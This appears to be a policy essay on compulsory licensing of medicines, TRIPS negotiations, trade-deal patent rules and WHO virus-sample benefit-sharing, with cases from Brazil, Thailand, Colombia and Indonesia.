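The negotiations give some idea of how large *R* was. Brazil asked for 65 cents a pill, or $237 a year per patient, although it could have bought the generic for $168. If it would have accepted its own proposal, it was willing to pay at least $5.2 million a year to avoid a fight. It then refused an offer of $400, which suggests that it expected a fight to cost less than about $17.4 million a year. Continuing to pay $580 would have made sense only if *R* was at least about $31 million a year. These bounds are rough, since a government may also refuse an offer to make its next threat more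 believable.

A change in the risk of retaliation changes the price even if no one issues a licence. Suppose Brazil saw a one-in-five chance of sanctions costing $100 million a year and expected set-up costs of $1 million, both invented figures. Then *R* is $21 million and Merck can charge up to $448. If the chance of sanctions falls to one in ten, *R* is $11 million and the most Merck can charge falls to $315. The Doha Declaration could lower prices by reducing the risk of retaliation.

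The risk can also rise again. For nearly three decades, WTO members had agreed not to bring "non-violation complaints" under TRIPS, in which a country claims to have lost an expected benefit even though nobody has broken a rule. In 2026 they failed to renew that agreement. *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’* argues that any country issuing a compulsory licence now invites a challenge. This may overstate the risk, because its author, Gopakumar, advises Third World Network, which campaigns on the issue, and the WTO's appeals system is not currently working. But even a moderate risk of a case should be included in *R*.

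The threat is also weaker when a country has fewer patients. If a country with 7,500 patients faced the same $15 million cost, the ceiling would be $2,168, and Merck could have kept its $580 price without risking an override. A smaller country would probably face smaller sanctions because it exports less, but registering a new drug and fighting a lawsuit don't get much cheaper with fewer patients.

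The formula doesn't explain why Merck stopped at $400 if it could have kept Brazil's business at $237. At $237 it would have taken in about $17.8 million a year from Brazil, compared with less than $200,000 from a 1.5 percent royalty on the generics. Merck may have thought Brazil was bluffing, because Brazil had settled every time before. It also had other customers to consider. Palmer (2007), in *Brazil rejects price of Merck's AIDS drug*, put Merck's likely loss at about $250 million over five years, but quoted an industry analyst who considered the precedent a bigger danger than the lost revenue. Brazil had taken its figure of 65 cents from Merck's price in Thailand. A company that sells in many countries may prefer to lose one of them to a generic if matching the generic's price there would mean matching it everywhere.

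### Retaliation against Thailand

Thailand went further than Brazil and faced worse consequences. Between November 2006 and January 2008 it issued licences on seven drugs: efavirenz, the HIV combination lopinavir/ritonavir, the heart drug clopidogrel and four cancer drugs. The licences on the heart and cancer drugs caused particular anger because many critics wrongly believed that governments could override patents only in an emergency or epidemic.

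*Government use licenses in Thailand* (Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues, 2011) describes what followed. In March 2007 Abbott, which sold lopinavir/ritonavir as Kaletra, withdrew its applications to market seven new drugs in Thailand. USTR moved Thailand to its Priority Watch List, a public ranking of governments whose treatment of intellectual property it objects to. In July the United States ended duty-free entry for Thai gold jewellery, polyethylene terephthalate (a plastic) and flat-screen televisions. The European Commission also applied pressure.

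Abbott retaliated in a way that only a patent owner can. The Thai government could buy a copy of Kaletra, but it could not copy drugs that were not yet on sale and whose test data Abbott held. Unlike tariffs, which hurt exporters, the retaliation hurt patients, and it was aimed at the ministry that had signed the licences.

Yamabhai and colleagues tried to measure the damage from the tariffs. American importers of the three products paid $30.8 million more in the first year. Thai exports of those products to the United States fell by $388 million, while exports to the rest of the world rose by $521 million. The net gain is weak evidence that the tariffs did little harm, because all of it came from jewellery, whose value moves with the price of gold. Television exports fell everywhere. The researchers found no sign that foreign investors had been put off. They also noted that nobody had produced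 evidence that the tariffs were a punishment for the licences, although Thai trade officials feared they were.

On the benefit side, the study estimated that 84,158 more patients would get one of the seven drugs over five years. Nearly half of them were clopidogrel patients, and the cancer figures assumed imports that had not yet begun. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, reports a separate estimate that the licences could save the Thai government about $370 million over five years, or $74 million a year, more than twice the added tariffs. The Thai evidence comes largely from people close to the policy. Yamabhai and colleagues worked in a health ministry research programme, and Wibulpolprasert and Chokevivat had helped carry out the licences.

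In April 2007, three months after Thailand issued a licence on lopinavir/ritonavir, Abbott responded by cutting the drug's yearly price from $2,200 to $1,000 in more than 40 countries. Most of these countries, which included Brazil, had taken no risk, whereas Thailand had faced retaliation.

Thailand then demanded much more. Its negotiators insisted that companies come within 5 percent of the generic price, and none of the discounts offered met that test. The formula explains why they could ask for so much. Before issuing a licence, a government will pay extra to avoid retaliation. Once it has issued the licence and the retaliation has arrived, most of the harm is done whatever it does next, so *R* is close to zero and the company has to compete with the generic almost directly. Novartis instead agreed to supply its cancer drug imatinib free to patients in households earning less than 1.7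 million baht a year, and Thailand suspended the licence.

The licences did not bring cheap pills immediately. Generic efavirenz arrived within a month, but lopinavir/ritonavir took a year and clopidogrel 20 months. Yamabhai and colleagues blame the delays on political instability and threats of legal action by the patent owners, who kept making sales in the meantime.

### Colombia tries twice

In 2016 Colombia moved towards a compulsory licence on the leukaemia drug imatinib. Switzerland and the United States objected, and Dunn and colleagues report that the United States even threatened to withdraw from Colombia's peace process. The savings on one drug could not make up for that. In the formula, the threat made *R* so large that almost any price was below the ceiling.

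Eight years later Colombia issued its first compulsory licence on a medicine, for dolutegravir, a standard HIV drug from ViiV Healthcare. The price fell from $1,224 per patient per year to $44, according to a campaigner's figures in Health Policy Watch's *Colombia issues compulsory license to get key generic HIV medicine dolutegravir* (2024). A 4 percent royalty brings the generic's price to about $46. For the roughly 50,000 people Colombia expected to supply, the generic would save about $59 million a year, so paying ViiV's old price would have made sense only if overriding the patent cost the country at least that much.

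ViiV Healthcare (2024) said it was disappointed, and that it had made proposals that would have met the government's public health goals. It then went to court with its partner Shionogi, but the Court of Justice of the Andean Community, to which Colombia belongs, dismissed the case on 27 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Andean Court upholds Colombia’s compulsory license for HIV treatment* (2026). By then Colombia had been using the generics for more than a year. The health ministry had declared the public interest in October 2023, and the first shipment arrived in February 2025, according to Raja (2025), in *Health*. MSF's *Colombia Lenacapavir Access Snapshot* (2026) cites a ministry estimate of about $73 million in savings. In March 2026 Colombia took the first formal step towards licences on two hepatitis C treatments.

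### How often governments have used the power

Dunn and colleagues counted 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which a government issued a compulsory licence, announced that it meant to, or received a formal request for one. Governments executed a licence in 91 cases, 49 ended without a compulsory licence, and nine were still pending. Of the 49, 23 ended because the patent owner offered a discount (14 cases), a voluntary licence (eight) or a donation (one). Roughly three-quarters of all cases therefore produced either a compulsory licence or a concession. The count leaves out private threats, which may be common, and a licence counts as executed even if the government never bought anything under it.

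High-income countries account for 43 of the 149 cases. Their share rose from 15 percent in the decade to 2014 to 54 percent in the decade to 2024. Expensive drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and then COVID-19, drove the increase. These figures include requests and threats, so they don't show that rich countries now issue most compulsory licences. High-income countries executed only 18 of their 43, a fifth of all licences executed since 2001. The United States and Thailand were the two most frequent applicants in the whole dataset, even though the US government put Thailand on a watch list.

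Governments have also become less willing to follow through. They did so in 70 percent of cases from 2001 to 2016 but in only a third of those from 2017 to 2024, although some of the recent cases are still open. Of 32 requests from campaigners and patient groups, only three led to a licence and eight to a discount or donation.

Lower prices do not always lead to more treatment. Wang (2026), in *Pharmaceutical access in medical security systems and health policy mobilization*, compared 103 WTO members from 2001 to 2024 and found no support for the claim that HIV licences significantly raised the share of patients on treatment. The finding is a useful check on the campaigners' account, but the comparison is poorly suited to detecting some real benefits. After Thailand issued its licence, Abbott cut its price in 40 countries, so countries without licences also benefited, which shrinks the measured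 difference between the two groups. Brazil already promised treatment to everyone who needed it, so its licence mostly saved money.

### When there is nothing to copy

Lopinavir/ritonavir shows how much a buyer's leverage depends on the generic's price. Abbott kept its price for African and least-developed countries at $500 a year from 2002 to 2009. These countries had every legal right to buy elsewhere, but *A win-win solution?*, an analysis of drug companies' separate prices for poor countries, reports that the cheapest generic cost more than $500 throughout that period. A $470 generic first appeared in August 2009.

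Colombia now has this problem with lenacapavir, Gilead's twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. MSF gives the American list price as about $28,000 a year, compared with an expected $40 for generics. Gilead has licensed six manufacturers to supply 120 countries, and Colombia is not one of them. The contracts forbid the manufacturers to sell to excluded countries, even where no patent blocks the sale. The licences for dolutegravir, by contrast, came through the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates licences with patent owners. Dunn and colleagues note that all of the Pool's licences let manufacturers supply an excluded country once it has issued a compulsory licence. Colombia could override Gilead's patents on the same legal grounds as it did ViiV's, but it would have nobody to buy generics from until a manufacturer outside Gilead's contracts learns to make the injection.

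## Where did the medicines coalition break apart?

In October 2001 African governments turned down an American offer that would have left Brazil and India exposed. Nobody has taken a similar stand for Colombia, which is excluded from Gilead's licence for lenacapavir. The licence covers South Africa and Thailand, which helped lead the earlier campaign, so both can expect cheap generics without campaigning for them.

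The coalition weakened gradually over two decades in four areas: the export system that WTO members negotiated after Doha, American trade deals, company licences, and the talks on COVID-19 vaccines.

### An export system that worked once

Countries without drug factories had trouble importing generics because a rule kept most goods made under a compulsory licence in the producer's home market. In paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration, WTO members called for an "expeditious solution" to this problem, and in August 2003 they waived the rule for medicines. In 2005 they agreed to make the waiver permanent by adding Article 31bis to TRIPS. The amendment took effect in 2017, after two-thirds of members had accepted it.

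Igbokwe and Tosato, in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, set out the procedure:

1. The importing country tells the TRIPS Council which drug it wants and how much it expects to need. Unless it is a least-developed country, it also certifies that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug has a patent there, it confirms that it has issued or will issue its own compulsory licence.
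2. The exporting country issues a compulsory licence to a manufacturer for no more than that quantity, normally after the manufacturer has tried to agree terms with the patent owner.
3. The manufacturer gives the product special packaging, colouring or shaping, posts the quantities and markings on a website, and exports the whole batch.
4. The patent owner receives payment in the exporting country, based on what the drug is worth to the importing one.

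If the importing country has underestimated its needs, it cannot raise the figure later.

In 2023, Igbokwe and Tosato found one completed use. After three years of preparation led by MSF, Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted a pill combining three HIV drugs. Canada licensed the generic company Apotex two months later, but the first shipment didn't leave until late 2008. Morin and Gold put the order at 260,000 packs, enough to treat about 21,700 people for a year at one pack per patient per month. A Cipla executive later said the amount supplied over two years was less than Cipla made in a month.

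Other attempts failed or stalled. Nepal asked for the cancer drug erlotinib in 2008, but the Indian company Natco withdrew its application after the patent owner sued. Bolivia asked for 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 and signed a supply agreement with a Canadian company, which was still waiting for a licence two years later.

Apotex blamed the complexity of the process and said it would not take part again. Canada had added its own restrictions, including a two-year limit on each licence and a closed list of eligible drugs. But Igbokwe and Tosato think the bigger problem is that a generic company can rarely make money this way. If an order adds a fixed cost of *F*, treats *Q* patients for a year and uses pills that cost *c* per patient to make, the company has to charge at least *c* + *F*/*Q* per patient to break even. Suppose registration, redesigned pills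 and lawyers cost $2 million, an invented figure. For an order the size of Rwanda's, that adds $92 per patient, about as much as the median price of HIV treatment in 2007. If ten countries combined orders of that size, the added cost would fall to about $9 per patient.

This is the case for pooled purchasing, which Igbokwe and Tosato consider the only workable strategy under the present rules. Article 31bis helps when at least half the members of a regional trade agreement are least-developed countries, a condition that only agreements in sub-Saharan Africa meet. A developing member can then re-export a drug it makes or imports under a compulsory licence to the other members that share the health problem. Countries elsewhere can coordinate their orders, but they can't re-export the drugs to each other. The southern and east African blocs have both planned joint purchasing but struggled to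 set up a body to run it.

Pooling would probably not have saved the system by itself. It lowers *F*/*Q*, but the patent owner can still read the public notifications, wait until the generic company has spent its money, and then cut its own price or donate the drug. A larger order gives the owner more reason to do this. The governments could promise to buy the generic regardless, but a health minister would then have to explain why the country was refusing free pills. Older HIV drugs were also usually easier to get outside the system. Ghana considered using it in 2005 but bought its drugs on the open market instead.

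Igbokwe and Tosato also argue that fear of retaliation cannot explain why countries avoid the system, because governments regularly issue compulsory licences for their own markets. This argument is only partly convincing, because an export licence needs two governments willing to offend the patent owner, and the exporting one gets no cheaper medicine in return.

The coalition also probably did not split over any of this. Morin and Gold quote the lawyer Frederick Abbott, who wrote that developing countries "stuck together better than the average family" in the 2003 talks, while the United States lacked broad support from other rich countries for its hard line. Based on 54 interviews and an analysis of more than a hundred press releases and open letters, Morin and Gold argue that all sides privately knew the mechanism would not work. They accepted it because everyone had publicly committed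 to consensus and nobody wanted the blame for refusing.

When members adopted the system, 37 developed countries promised never to import under it, or to do so only in extreme urgency. Their promises removed most of the world's buying power from a system that depended on large orders. Some of those countries regretted this when they ran short of COVID-19 vaccines.

### Trade deals, one country at a time

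TRIPS sets minimum standards, so any two governments can agree on stricter ones, known as TRIPS-plus rules. In the early 2000s, the United States began systematically offering access to its market in return for these rules.

Data exclusivity is one of the most important of these rules. A regulator normally approves a generic by relying on the originator's clinical trials and asking only for proof that the copy behaves the same way in the body. Data exclusivity bars the regulator from relying on those trials for a fixed period. The generic company must then wait or repeat the trials, even if the drug has no patent or the government has overridden the patent. Igbokwe and Tosato list American agreements with Jordan, Singapore, Chile, Australia and Morocco that include exclusivity periods of three to five years. Several of these agreements also lengthen patents to make up for delays at the patent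 office or the drug regulator.

Jordan, Singapore and Australia also agreed to issue compulsory licences only to remedy anti-competitive conduct, for public non-commercial use, or in cases of extreme urgency. Singapore and Australia agreed to this after the Doha Declaration had confirmed that every government could choose its own grounds.

In return they got lower tariffs. Morocco's agreement made more than 95 percent of trade in consumer and industrial goods duty-free immediately. Peru and Colombia already sold many goods to the United States duty-free, but under a programme that Congress had to keep renewing. Their trade agreements made that access permanent. Thailand's loss of duty-free entry for its jewellery gave governments a reason to value that permanence.

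When a country agrees to stronger intellectual property protection in exchange for tariff cuts, as Morocco did, only that country gets the tariff cuts. But TRIPS requires it to give the same protection to companies from every other member, with no exception for new trade agreements. When Jordan granted data exclusivity to American drug companies, Swiss and German companies got it too, without their governments having to offer anything in return. Drahos has described the process as a ratchet, because each deal sets the minimum for the next.

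Signing a trade deal can be sensible for each country and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of ten countries would gain 5 from signing a deal and lose 3 from its stricter patent rules. Each signature also makes every other country 1 worse off, because generic companies lose a market and American negotiators gain a precedent. Signing leaves a country 2 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten sign, each gains 2 from its own signature and loses 9 from the others', so each ends up 7 worse off than if nobody had signed.

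It is harder to establish how much the deals raised prices. Oxfam, which campaigned against them, examined 103 medicines launched in Jordan since 2001 without patent protection there. It reported in 2007 that at least 79 percent had no generic competitor because of data exclusivity. Jordan is a small market, so some of those drugs might have had no competitor anyway.

Igbokwe and Tosato think critics exaggerate the damage, at least to export licences. After a public backlash, the United States signed agreements with Peru, Colombia, Panama and South Korea that refer to the Doha Declaration and put no limits on such licences. The new agreement with Mexico and Canada included ten years of data exclusivity for biologic medicines, which are made from living cells, until Congress removed the provision. Colombia's experience supports their view, since it signed its American trade deal in 2006 and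 still issued a compulsory licence on dolutegravir in 2024. But the later agreements kept a softer form of data exclusivity, and American policy has since hardened again. Gopakumar reports that the Trump administration's trade agreement with Argentina requires the country to quickly repeal its restriction on patents for minor changes to existing products. India has a similar rule, which American trade reports regularly list as a grievance.

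### Licences that leave out the middle

Drug companies can use voluntary licences to divide buyers without help from a trade ministry. These licences let generic companies make a patented drug, usually for a list of countries the patent owner chooses. Baker finds that governments often used compulsory licences between 2003 and 2008, then turned to voluntary ones after the Medicines Patent Pool began work in 2010. The lists often leave out upper-middle-income countries, including in licences the Pool negotiates.

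Gilead signed its lenacapavir licences in October 2024, before any regulator had approved the injection for preventing HIV. The countries excluded from the licences include Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, which had all hosted HIV prevention trials of the drug.

Gilead's licence makes it harder to campaign for wider access because it covers South Africa, which has one of the largest HIV epidemics in the world and some of the most experienced treatment activists. If Gilead had excluded South Africa, Colombia would have had a powerful ally with the same complaint. Because it is covered, South Africa would gain nothing for its own patients by backing a Colombian compulsory licence and might annoy Washington. Gilead's licence also binds suppliers such as Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, the kind of Indian manufacturer Brazil turned to in 2007. A company outside Gilead's contracts would have to recover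 the cost of developing its copy from sales in the excluded countries alone.

The list of countries a licence covers can change, too. Baker chose the 15 countries in the study from those that Gilead had left out of its 2014 licences for hepatitis C drugs. Thailand was one of them, but it is included in the licensing for lenacapavir. A company has good reason to include countries whose governments have overridden patents before, though Brazil's exclusion suggests that it also weighs how much a market can pay.

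The licence has a strong defence. Most people with HIV live in countries it covers, and they stand to get a cheap generic within a few years of the drug's approval in the United States. Africa waited far longer for affordable HIV treatment. A company may agree to a licence only if it excludes richer countries, where the company expects to earn its profits. On this view, the coalition split because its poorest members had got what they wanted. That is largely true of lenacapavir, but those members now depend on a licence that covers one drug, and they may need allies when a company refuses to license the next one.

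### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa tried to revive the broad coalition. They asked WTO members to waive TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19, until most of the world's population was immune. The waiver would have meant that governments didn't need to work through patents one at a time. More than a hundred countries eventually supported it.

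In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines only. The European Union, Switzerland and Britain remained opposed, arguing that existing compulsory licences were enough. India, South Africa, the United States and the EU then negotiated a draft among themselves, and ministers adopted a version of it on 17 June 2022, twenty months after the original proposal.

The decision is much narrower than what India and South Africa had asked for. For five years, a developing country may authorise a company to make COVID-19 vaccines without seeking the patent owner's consent, and the company may export any share of its output. The freedom to export was the main addition, since governments could already override patents for their own use in an emergency. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend the decision to treatments and tests, but they missed that deadline and still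 could not agree in early 2024.

For the coalition, vaccines were an odd place to concede, because overriding a patent helps least with them. A chemist can work out how to copy a pill, but making an mRNA vaccine takes know-how that companies keep secret. According to Baker, Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna refused to share theirs with a WHO programme set up for manufacturers in South Africa and 14 other low- and middle-income countries, and the decision gave nobody a way to force them to. Treatments would have suited generic companies far better. But Pfizer had licensed its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, through the Medicines Patent Pool for 95 countries in November 2021, so many governments had less reason to insist by the time members discussed treatments.

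The decision has had little effect. At a TRIPS Council meeting reported in WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026), some members called it limited in scope and late, and one blamed bureaucratic burdens for how little it had been used. Other members replied that the vaccines had been developed so quickly because of strong patent protection, and that voluntary partnerships worked better. Companies signed more than 450 of those partnerships during the pandemic, but Baker notes that nearly all were manufacturing contracts under the originator's tight control, mostly for filling and packaging vials.

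By mid-2022 the world also had more vaccine than it could distribute, so even a full waiver then would have changed little. A full waiver in late 2020 might have mattered more, but only if somebody had made the companies teach their methods.

### The moratorium that lapsed in 2026

The WTO moratorium on non-violation complaints lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, closed without renewing it, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). Such complaints challenge a policy that breaks no rule.

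Rich and poor countries were mostly on the same side of this question. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) names Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea among those that wanted to extend the moratorium or make it permanent. The United States and Switzerland were the main opponents. The moratorium lapsed because it became tied to a second moratorium, which stopped governments from charging customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads.

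Washington wanted the ban on digital duties to be permanent. In *WTO General Council Meeting*, the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), says the United States agreed to a compromise that would have extended both the ban and the patents moratorium to the end of 2030. He says 164 members supported it and two did not. Brazil and Türkiye blocked the extension of the digital ban, according to Gervais (2026) in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*. Türkiye gave way in May, but Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that Brazil did not. Barloon then announced that the patents moratorium "will not be resurrected". Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the WTO's General Council met again in October without taking any decisions. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

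So Brazil, which had negotiated the Doha Declaration with the Americans, declined a deal that would have protected compulsory licences for four more years. The consensus rule had also come to favour the United States. In 2001 the United States needed everyone's agreement to get a trade round, and developing countries could withhold theirs. In 2026 the moratorium ended unless everyone agreed to keep it, so the United States could demand concessions in return for its consent and was content to see no deal.

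Members disagree about whether they can now file these complaints. Article 64 of TRIPS suspended them for five years and required members to use that time to agree by consensus on how they would work, which members never did. The United States and Switzerland argue that complaints are now available. Most members think they must first reach that agreement, and Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that several countries backed this argument in April. The American reading seems closer to the text, because suspending something for five years implies that it applies afterwards. Gervais also thinks members can now file.

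Winning such a complaint would be much harder, because the complaining government must show that it lost a benefit it could reasonably have expected. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) points out that price controls on medicines are so common that nobody could claim surprise. That reasoning applies even more strongly to compulsory licences, since TRIPS itself provides for them. The United States and Switzerland have also said that such complaints cannot be brought against measures covered by TRIPS exceptions. According to the blog, anyone is unlikely to file soon, and the United States has brought no WTO case of any kind since 2019.

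Gervais expects the lapse to matter more as a threat in bilateral talks. Colombia's dolutegravir licence shows how a small threat could matter. The usual remedy in these cases is compensation. If Colombia had seen a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of having to repay everything it saved, about $1,178 per patient per year, the expected cost would have been about $59 per patient per year. ViiV could then have charged up to $105, rather than $46, before a licence became the cheaper option. Colombia should still have issued the licence, but a ministry offered a discount close to the generic price might not.

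Gopakumar adds that several trade agreements tie their own non-violation clauses to the WTO moratorium, so complaints may now be possible under those agreements too. That gives the United States another reason to bypass the WTO.

### Interests, side deals or weak capacity?

The political scientist Amrita Narlikar distinguishes blocs, whose members share an identity and work together on many issues, from alliances that form around a single issue. The medicines coalition combined the two. The African Group was a bloc and still is one, but its alliance with Brazil, India and Thailand rested on a single issue, and that alliance broke apart.

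Diverging interests made a split in the coalition possible but did not determine when it would come. WTO members have let the least-developed countries postpone drug patents until 2033, so stricter patent rules threaten them less directly than they threaten Brazil. India has companies that copy drugs and companies that earn money as licensees, and often the same company does both. But the gap between the poorest countries and the rest was just as wide in 2001, when the coalition held.

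Weak capacity explains why countries fail to use rights they already have, but it doesn't explain why the coalition broke apart, because the ministries were no stronger in 2001, when it held together. Baker's 15 countries all left some of their legal freedom unused, and the African purchasing bodies barely got started. The WTO Secretariat found that 39 percent of developing members had not notified it of any new or amended intellectual property law since 2010, compared with 18 percent of developed members. A government with a handful of trade lawyers will also struggle to judge what a data exclusivity clause will cost in ten years.

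Side deals are the explanation that best fits the timing. Narlikar and Odell studied another coalition at the Doha conference, the Like-Minded Group, for Odell's *Negotiating Trade*. Its dozen or so members, led by India, demanded changes to existing trade agreements and offered nothing in return. In the final days other members left, several after individual offers, and India ended up almost alone. The medicines coalition, which included some of the same governments, won at the same conference. It was luckier in its cause, and it was also willing to accept weaker wording, which gave its members a result they could share.

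After Doha, the offers took a different form. In 2001 the African governments could read the American proposal in a draft that everyone had, and they knew the conference might fail if they all refused it. Morocco negotiated alone in 2003 and had no such assurance. If it had refused data exclusivity, it would have lost its tariff cuts, and the United States could have signed with another country. The countries included in Gilead's licence did not even have to give anything up.

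Drahos's preference for networks over formal coalitions only partly answers this. A network of officials, campaigners and generic companies can warn a government about a bad clause, but it can't make up for the exports the government would lose by refusing to sign. Baker comes closer by proposing that middle-income countries issue compulsory licences together, so that their combined orders attract a manufacturer. For lenacapavir, that would mean Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Argentina and Peru acting at the same time, while each has its own trade relationship with the United States to protect.

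## What did countries gain by withholding virus samples?

A government left out of a drug company's licence may still control something the industry needs. Vaccine makers work from samples of dangerous viruses, or from their genetic sequences, and many of those viruses first appear in countries that would struggle to buy the finished vaccine. Such a country can gain leverage by withholding samples even if, unlike Brazil in its dispute with Merck, it has no other supplier.

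### Indonesia stops sending samples

For half a century, countries freely shared virus samples with the WHO's influenza network. The network's laboratories studied how the viruses were changing, and companies used the samples, without paying for them, to make vaccines.

At the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a strain of bird flu that scientists feared would cause the next pandemic. No country was worse affected at the time. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company developed from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared H5N1 viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the patented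 products that companies in rich countries made from them.

Indonesia wanted guaranteed access to vaccines and antiviral drugs. It invoked the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, nobody had explicitly used the treaty in a dispute over human pathogens before.

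Indonesia withheld virus samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, but the main disagreement remained unresolved. WHO members settled it in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The 2009 influenza pandemic began during the talks and probably made a settlement more urgent, so Indonesia's refusal may not have been the only cause of the agreement.

### What the influenza framework gives in return

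WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* describes two benefits. Companies sign agreements to supply WHO with set percentages of the vaccines, antivirals and tests they make in the next influenza pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution, currently $28 million in total, to help countries with weak health systems prepare.

By December 2025 the WHO had signed more than 100 supply agreements, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. They secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The WHO would get its share of vaccines as they leave the factory, without waiting for rich countries' orders to be filled. If companies made 4 billion doses in the first year (an invented figure), the WHO would receive about 440 million, enough to give two doses to 220 million people,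 which is fewer than the more than 280 million who live in Indonesia.

Companies have paid a modest $350 million since the framework began in 2011, and $28 million a year comes to about $330,000 for each of the 86 countries it has supported. The larger promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since then. In the interview *One world, one health*, the virologist Malik Peiris cites the vaccines and drugs that the WHO distributed in 2009 as an example of benefit sharing, but that was two years before the framework existed.

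Still, developing countries had no claim to any of this before. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, Anne Huvos, who heads the secretariat, calls the framework the world's "only functioning" system of its kind.

### Why the refusal worked

Few governments could supply the virus samples that vaccine makers needed. Other Asian countries also had H5N1, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, notes that Indonesia won support from other developing nations, including some in the region. If a neighbour had offered a similar strain for free, companies would have had little reason to give up a tenth of their output.

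Brazil was less successful in 2016. Its laws on biological material made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus, and the two sides were still discussing terms when Zika spread to Puerto Rico. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could then collect the virus on American territory, so the negotiations no longer mattered.

Vaccine makers also had no quick substitute for the samples. Influenza viruses change, so a vaccine based on an old strain may protect poorly against a new one. In 2007 companies generally needed the virus itself. Today a genetic sequence is often enough to start work, as it was for COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020. Unlike the machines that chipmakers depend on, a sequence can be copied for free, so a country loses control of it once anyone posts it publicly.

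Finally, the WHO could make Indonesia a promise that would hold. Indonesia had to hand over its samples long before it would receive any vaccine, so a vague assurance of help in a future pandemic would have meant little. Because the WHO's network held samples that companies wanted, it could get each company to sign a contract while the company still needed them.

### Does withholding samples endanger everyone?

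Withholding samples is risky because a virus can spread beyond the country that is bargaining over it. Without fresh samples, laboratories may miss a mutation that helps the virus spread between people, and vaccine makers may prepare for the wrong strain. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called Indonesia's refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health". The people at risk included Indonesians, as well as people in other poor countries who had no part in the decision.

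Defenders of the refusal reply that the old arrangement was dangerous too, mainly for people who could expect no vaccine. Peter Horby, an infectious disease researcher interviewed alongside Peiris, thought Indonesia's objection helped because it forced people to consider fairer sharing. In November 2026, Pakistan made the related argument that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back" (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On this view, countries are less likely to refuse to share samples during an outbreak if the terms are agreed in advance.

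That is a good argument for having a settlement, but it doesn't show that Indonesia's way of getting one was safe. H5N1 did not become a pandemic in 2007. If it had, the months without samples could have led to many deaths, and few people would now call the refusal a success. Indonesia's threat was believable partly because the country had so little to lose. It could not afford the vaccine anyway, so by refusing it mostly gave up the network's analysis of its viruses.

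The objection is weaker against countries that set their terms before an outbreak. Countries are now trying to do that for other diseases in negotiations at the WHO.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The influenza framework covered only a narrow class of viruses, which excluded COVID-19, and the WTO's COVID-19 waiver gave poorer countries little. In May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20 percent of their real-time production. Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* explains that they would donate at least 10 percent of production and supply the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices, under legally binding contracts.

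A fixed share of output was one of developing countries' key requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). They did less well on technology transfer, where rich countries protecting their industries got wording that left it discretionary.

None of this is in force. The agreement opens for signature only after members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and it then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. After a ninth round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Patnaik's *A Closer Look* (2026) reported that informal consultations were continuing in Geneva in the first week of December.

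Much of the dispute is about how to get manufacturers to participate. The 20 percent target applies only to companies that join, and a company that can get a sequence without joining has little reason to promise a fifth of its output. The African Group therefore proposes a "federated model" in which countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting either.

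The European Union opposes standard contracts of this kind, and its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Most developing-country blocs took the same position as Indonesia in September.

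Negotiators also have to settle which laboratories and databases will take part. They have yet to decide whether to exclude influenza viruses, which have their own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

### Separate deals with the United States

The United States has left the WHO and is not in these talks. It dismantled its main aid agency, and since late 2025 it has offered African governments health funding and asked many of them for specimens. At least eleven have signed specimen-sharing agreements, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026). Public Citizen is an American advocacy group that favours a strong WHO system, but the texts of the agreements support its main concern.

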